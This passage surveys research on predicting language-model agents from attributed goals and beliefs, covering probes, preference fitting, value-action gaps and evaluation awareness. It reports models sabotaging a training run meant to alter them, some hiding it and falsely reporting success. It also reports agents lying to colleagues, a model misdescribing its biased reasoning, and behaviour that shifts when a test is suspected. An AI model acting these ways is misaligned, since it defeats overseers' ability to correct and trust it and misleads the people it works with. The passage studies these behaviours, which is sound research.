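In one example, engineers train a system to classify pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and reward it when its answer matches their judgement. One system might learn to report what it believes about the code, and another to predict what the engineers will say. If the engineers make no mistakes during training, both systems earn the full reward. They give different answers only later, when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice.

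Friedl and colleagues proved that training isn't guaranteed to produce the honest system if the training relies only on behaviour and doesn't favour one fully capable system over another. The proof doesn't establish how often such training would produce the dishonest system. The outcome is worse if the engineers make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, because every fully capable system will then repeat the engineers' judgements. A similar theorem covers goals in general. If two goals would lead to the same actions throughout training, the system may end up with either.

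Developers can often run a system in a new situation before they release it, so they don't have to infer anything. But *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, a finite number of tests may not show how it behaves at other times.

### Looking inside

Developers also have the system's parameters and can record every number it computes. They could in principle use this information to distinguish between world models that fit the same behaviour, but it is hard to work out which of those numbers represent a belief or a goal.

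Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a full description of a grid with walls and asked it to find its way to a goal square. They then trained a probe, a small program that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was right about 70 to 75% of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model's position close to the correct squares, but often missed walls.

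The researchers treated the probe's map as the model's beliefs and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on this map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. But with only four possible moves, and sometimes two equally good ones, even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look correct.

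Of all the model's moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% were optimal on the real grid. We would therefore have predicted the model better by assuming that its beliefs about the grid were correct than by using the beliefs decoded by the probe. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares for the goal and the model's position, the decoded maps fitted more of the model's moves than the real grid did, though this also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

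A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use to choose its moves. To test for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal numbers with numbers from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the numbers in a single layer, at the points where the probe worked, had no effect, so the researchers could not show that the decoded map guided the model.

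## How well goals and beliefs predict language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it read files, send messages and take other actions. Most people who use these agents can't inspect the model's parameters, so they predict an agent's actions as they would a person's, from what it seems to want and believe.

Suppose an agent says it cares about the environment, but then catches as many fish as it can in a simulated fishery. We may have been wrong to think it had that goal. It may have the goal in a conversation about the environment but not in a fishery. Random token sampling may have produced an unusual run. Or the agent may have the goal and believe that catching fewer fish would serve it, yet still not act on it, just as Ann may want above all to catch the train and still stay in her chair. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give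 some evidence about which explanation is right, though few researchers set out to distinguish between them.

### Preferences in simple choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a random utility model to the answers. Each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

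P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

The formula fitted the larger models better. They also rarely had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Their choices between gambles also followed expected utility theory more closely.

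When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This score doesn't show why they named a different option in the other cases. Random sampling may have produced a different answer, the fitted utilities may have been slightly off, or the models may rank options differently when they write an answer than when they choose between two lettered options.

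Even coherent preferences can depend on how the options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect transitivity in choices between investments. But moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts are systematic, so they come from unstable preferences and not just from sampling. Asking in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, averages out the effect of order, but someone predicting a single choice still has to know which option comes first.

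A hypothetical choice also has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They picked the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and all twenty had similar preferences. So models show preferences both in choices about imaginary outcomes and in choices that determine what they do next.

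### From stated values to actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared language models' stated values with the actions they selected. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or religion. Separately, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between.

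The predictions were right more than 80% of the time, but always predicting "agree" would do almost as well, because the models gave that answer in about 70 to 80% of cases. Shen and colleagues also calculated F1 scores, which here measure how well the stated values pick out the rarer "disagree" actions. The scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, where random guessing would score about 0.3 and perfect prediction 1.

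Sampling probably explains little of this, because the researchers averaged eight versions of each question and found that repeated answers varied by less than 5%. Matching actions to the wrong values may explain more. One model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management. People from the relevant cultures rated 88% of a sample of the actions as correct, so some of the apparent conflicts may involve actions that don't express the intended value.

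Games give a more precise comparison because the payoffs show what each choice costs. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested three models with ten established tests of preference, five new ones of their own, and three games about sharing costs and resources. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale, they represented what a model wants as

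U = *m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *e*E

where X is the model's own payoff, Y its partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

In the preference tests, all three models gave their own payoff and their partner's about equal weight, so *a* was near 0.5. In the games, *a* was near zero. This difference is large enough to change a model's choice. Suppose a model can take 10 tokens and leave its partner none, or take 6 and leave 6, and it considers only the two payoffs. If *a* is 0.5, the options are worth 5 and 6 to it, so it shares. If *a* is 0, they are worth 10 and 6, so it takes the 10.

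Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the tests to predict the last round of each game. The models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, since no later rounds remained and the prompts had told the models how their partner would play. However, preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. The models' preferences therefore seem fairly stable across games, and the mistake was to assume that preferences shown in the tests would carry over to the games.

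The estimated goals can differ between games too. When the researchers instructed models to care only about the environment, the average fitted weight on the environment was 0.99 in one game and 0.88 in another, but 0.42 in the third. The instruction may have had less effect in that game, or the formula may describe the models' goals badly there. The estimates also depend on which mistakes the researchers allowed for, such as ignoring later rounds or repeating the last move. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about irrational agents, a different list of possible mistakes could lead to different estimated goals.

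### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

If a model wants an outcome, we would expect it to work harder when good work brings that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

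The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. For every task, a model wrote one version with an outcome it had ranked highly and another with an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of AI judges compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran the same comparison with other differences between the prompts:

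| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could produce better work, because a simple plea improved it, and the judges could notice the improvement.

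A desire leads to effort only with a suitable belief, so this apparent gap between goal and act may exist because the models did not believe that any sponsor existed. However, the models did worse work when winning would supposedly fund something harmful, which counts against this explanation. That could still be a habit from safety training, which the wording alone might trigger. Another possibility is that the fitted utilities describe only how a model answers when asked to choose, in which case it was wrong to attribute a desire for those outcomes to the model.

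Preferences do affect effort or results in some other settings. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects on how well they did tasks. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

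### Running one scenario many times

Researchers can put a model into the same situation many times, which they can't do with Ann. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a fictional scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. In the scenario, the agent works at an AI company where a team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent's files show that it has already objected, that the project leader has overruled it, and that the training run will start that night.

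Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs. It hid what it had done in 11 of these and told the team in the other 8. In one of the 11, it zeroed out the data that specified what to remove, so the training appeared to work but removed nothing, and it then reported success. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs, always openly, and Grok 4.3 interfered in 3.

If we had attributed to Gemini the goal of stopping the removal, we would nearly always have been right that it would interfere, but we couldn't have said whether it would hide the interference. For Claude Opus 4.6, even whether it would interfere was uncertain. With only twenty runs, its true rate of interference could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82%.

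Sampling alone could explain these differences between runs, but the situations weren't identical, because another AI model played the agent's colleagues and simulated its computer, and its replies could vary. We also can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a different goal in the runs where it didn't interfere, or the same goal with a different result. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

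A scenario in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows the same combination of a predictable goal and less predictable means. Four employees let their AI agents decide who will work on which task. Private messages reveal that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, want to avoid working with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. The agents have instructions to keep private matters private, and their colleagues' agents keep asking for reasons.

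Nobody told the agents to avoid Bob, but 135 of the 140 agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) tried to. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 misled their colleagues by presenting a true consideration as their real reason, and 28 did neither. Some of this variation comes from differences between the seven models rather than sampling. For example, every agent running on Kimi K3 misled its colleagues in one of these two ways.

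A fuller description of the agents' goals makes their methods easier to predict. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed that Alice or Carol wanted to avoid Bob. A moderate confidentiality instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%. A prediction based only on the agents' goal of avoiding Bob would have omitted confidentiality, a second goal that affected what they said.

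But we can easily attribute too general a trait to a model. In the main scenario, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive, which might suggest that the model is fairly honest. In a variant, a colleague asked Alice for a meeting at the only time Bob was free. The agent could have moved the meeting, but in 8 of 10 runs it presented it as fixed and used it as an excuse. The variant also included the strong confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

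### Random and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They divided it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

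Suppose a model attempts a coding task many times and its code passes a test in 70% of attempts. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The bias is 0.3, so bias² is 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.21 / 0.3, or 70%. A model that fails the test every time has an error-incoherence of zero, because its failure is predictable.

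Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

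Larger models' errors weren't reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors became more consistent with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for a quiz, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

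Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI systems to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support the claim that long tasks produce inconsistent errors, but the researchers measured how far a model's answers were from the correct answer, not from its own goal. A model may consistently give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact. Inconsistent acts are weak evidence of unstable goals, because a model may also pursue one goal by different means each time, as Alice's and Carol's agents did.

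### Forecasting an agent's next steps

Taraz and colleagues remark that if we attribute a goal to an agent after seeing the first half of a run, we can forecast the second half "far better" than we could without the goal, but they give no measurement. The claim is plausible, since an agent that has argued for half an hour against working with Bob will probably keep doing so. However, we could make that forecast without attributing a goal, just by assuming that the agent will carry on as before.

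To measure how much goals help prediction, researchers could stop each run halfway and ask two groups of forecasters for probabilities of what the agent will do next. One group would state a goal and reason from it, while the other would use only which model the agent runs on and how often such agents have done each thing. Goals would improve the forecasts mainly when circumstances change, such as when a colleague offers Alice a new excuse.

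The closest measured result comes from games. Abels and colleagues used a model's fitted preferences and typical mistakes from one game to predict its choices in another with different rules. In most cases, this method predicted at least as many choices correctly as assuming that the model pursued its instructed goals perfectly. This shows that attributed goals can help predict choices in new situations, although the researchers also transferred the mistakes, and they predicted choices in other games, not later steps in the same run.

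### What models say about their own answers

We could also ask a model what it will do. Betley and colleagues found that models can describe their own answers inaccurately, though the researchers didn't ask models to forecast their own behaviour.

In one experiment, a user asks a model for its most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is below a threshold and to a bad cause if it is above. In other versions, a high estimate helps the good cause. Most models' estimates moved towards whichever side helped the good cause.

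In one case the threshold was 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. Some Qwen models openly wrote that they were aiming for the good cause. If we had believed Claude's description, we would have attributed the wrong goal to it and so wrongly expected the same estimate whichever way the bet went. We would have predicted the shift if we had attributed to it a preference for the good cause.

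In another experiment, researchers asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user. Many models presented their choices as random but tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

To test self-prediction properly, researchers would need to describe a situation to a model, ask how likely it is to take each option, and then put it in that situation many times. They would also need to compare its forecasts with those of another model given the same evidence, because a model might do well only by knowing how language models usually behave.

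### Models that suspect they are being tested

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, so developers can be wrong about what it will do in real use. Models differ widely in how often they write that they might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues found that, in the scenario about the AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, while models from other developers each did so in at most 2.

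Suppose a model said it suspected it was being tested in 90% of its test runs. Out of 200 runs, it would seem to think the situation was real in only about 20. Even if it behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence. The model might also have been suspicious in some of those 20 runs without saying so.

Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show an effect. Taraz et al. found that suspicion didn't stop agents from deceiving their colleagues.

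A model can also mistake real use for a test. Taraz and colleagues describe an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about agents acting on the real internet, with real people. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away the evidence that they weren't. Tests become less representative when a model can tell them apart from real use and acts differently, not when it is equally suspicious in both.

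A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test resembles Scriven's contrapredictive agent in one way, because the predictor's activity affects the behaviour being studied. But the model need not have the goal of proving anyone wrong, or even any knowledge of what was predicted. It may have the goal of scoring well, a belief that nothing it does to simulated people matters, or a habit from training. Suppose a model asks permission before deleting files when it suspects a test, and deletes them without asking when it doesn't. A tester who knew this could tell the model so and still be right, whereas a contrapredictive agent would falsify any prediction it was told about its choice.

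The prediction failed in this case because the testers wrongly assumed that the model believed the situation was real. If they knew what it believed in each situation, they might be able to predict its actions well. But to find out how it acts when it isn't suspicious, they need tests it can't distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

### Whether "belief" and "desire" are the right words

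Christopher Summerfield, Vansh Gupta and others object to the vocabulary used in these experiments. As Taraz and colleagues summarise the objection, researchers observe some behaviour, describe it with an everyday psychological word such as "scheming", and then treat the word as proof of the corresponding mental state. Taraz and colleagues reply that they use such words because the words help predict what agents do, and that they make no claim about what the words would mean in a human mind.

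*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defends a stronger version of this reply, taken from Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Other philosophers require that something inside the system represents what it believes. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence on this requirement. They could estimate a model's utilities from its internal numbers, more accurately for larger models. But as with Arghal and colleagues' probe, those numbers may play no part in producing the model's choices.

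The predictive view also explains why the words "belief" and "desire" fit language models less well than they fit animals, whose wants are easier to guess. A change in the prompt can alter what a model seems to believe, or lead it to play a character who believes something else. And when a model only produces text, we have no other behavior to check its statements against.

Animal behavior also illustrates how to test whether a psychological word is justified. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it whines the same way even when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, the simpler explanation, that it has learned a habit, becomes more likely.

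Taraz and colleagues ran a similar check on the meeting excuse. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually suggested moving the other meeting. When she wanted to avoid him, agents running on some models treated the same meeting as fixed. Attributing the goal of avoiding Bob to these agents explains the difference and would have let us predict it.

The fitted utilities in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment predict what a model will choose but not how well it will write. We can reasonably call them preferences between options, but calling them desires would wrongly suggest that a model will work to satisfy them. The predictive defence also requires us to decide which goals and beliefs an agent has before it acts. If we give the agent a new goal whenever it surprises us, we can explain anything it does afterwards without being able to predict it, which was Reid's complaint about the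 "strongest" motive.
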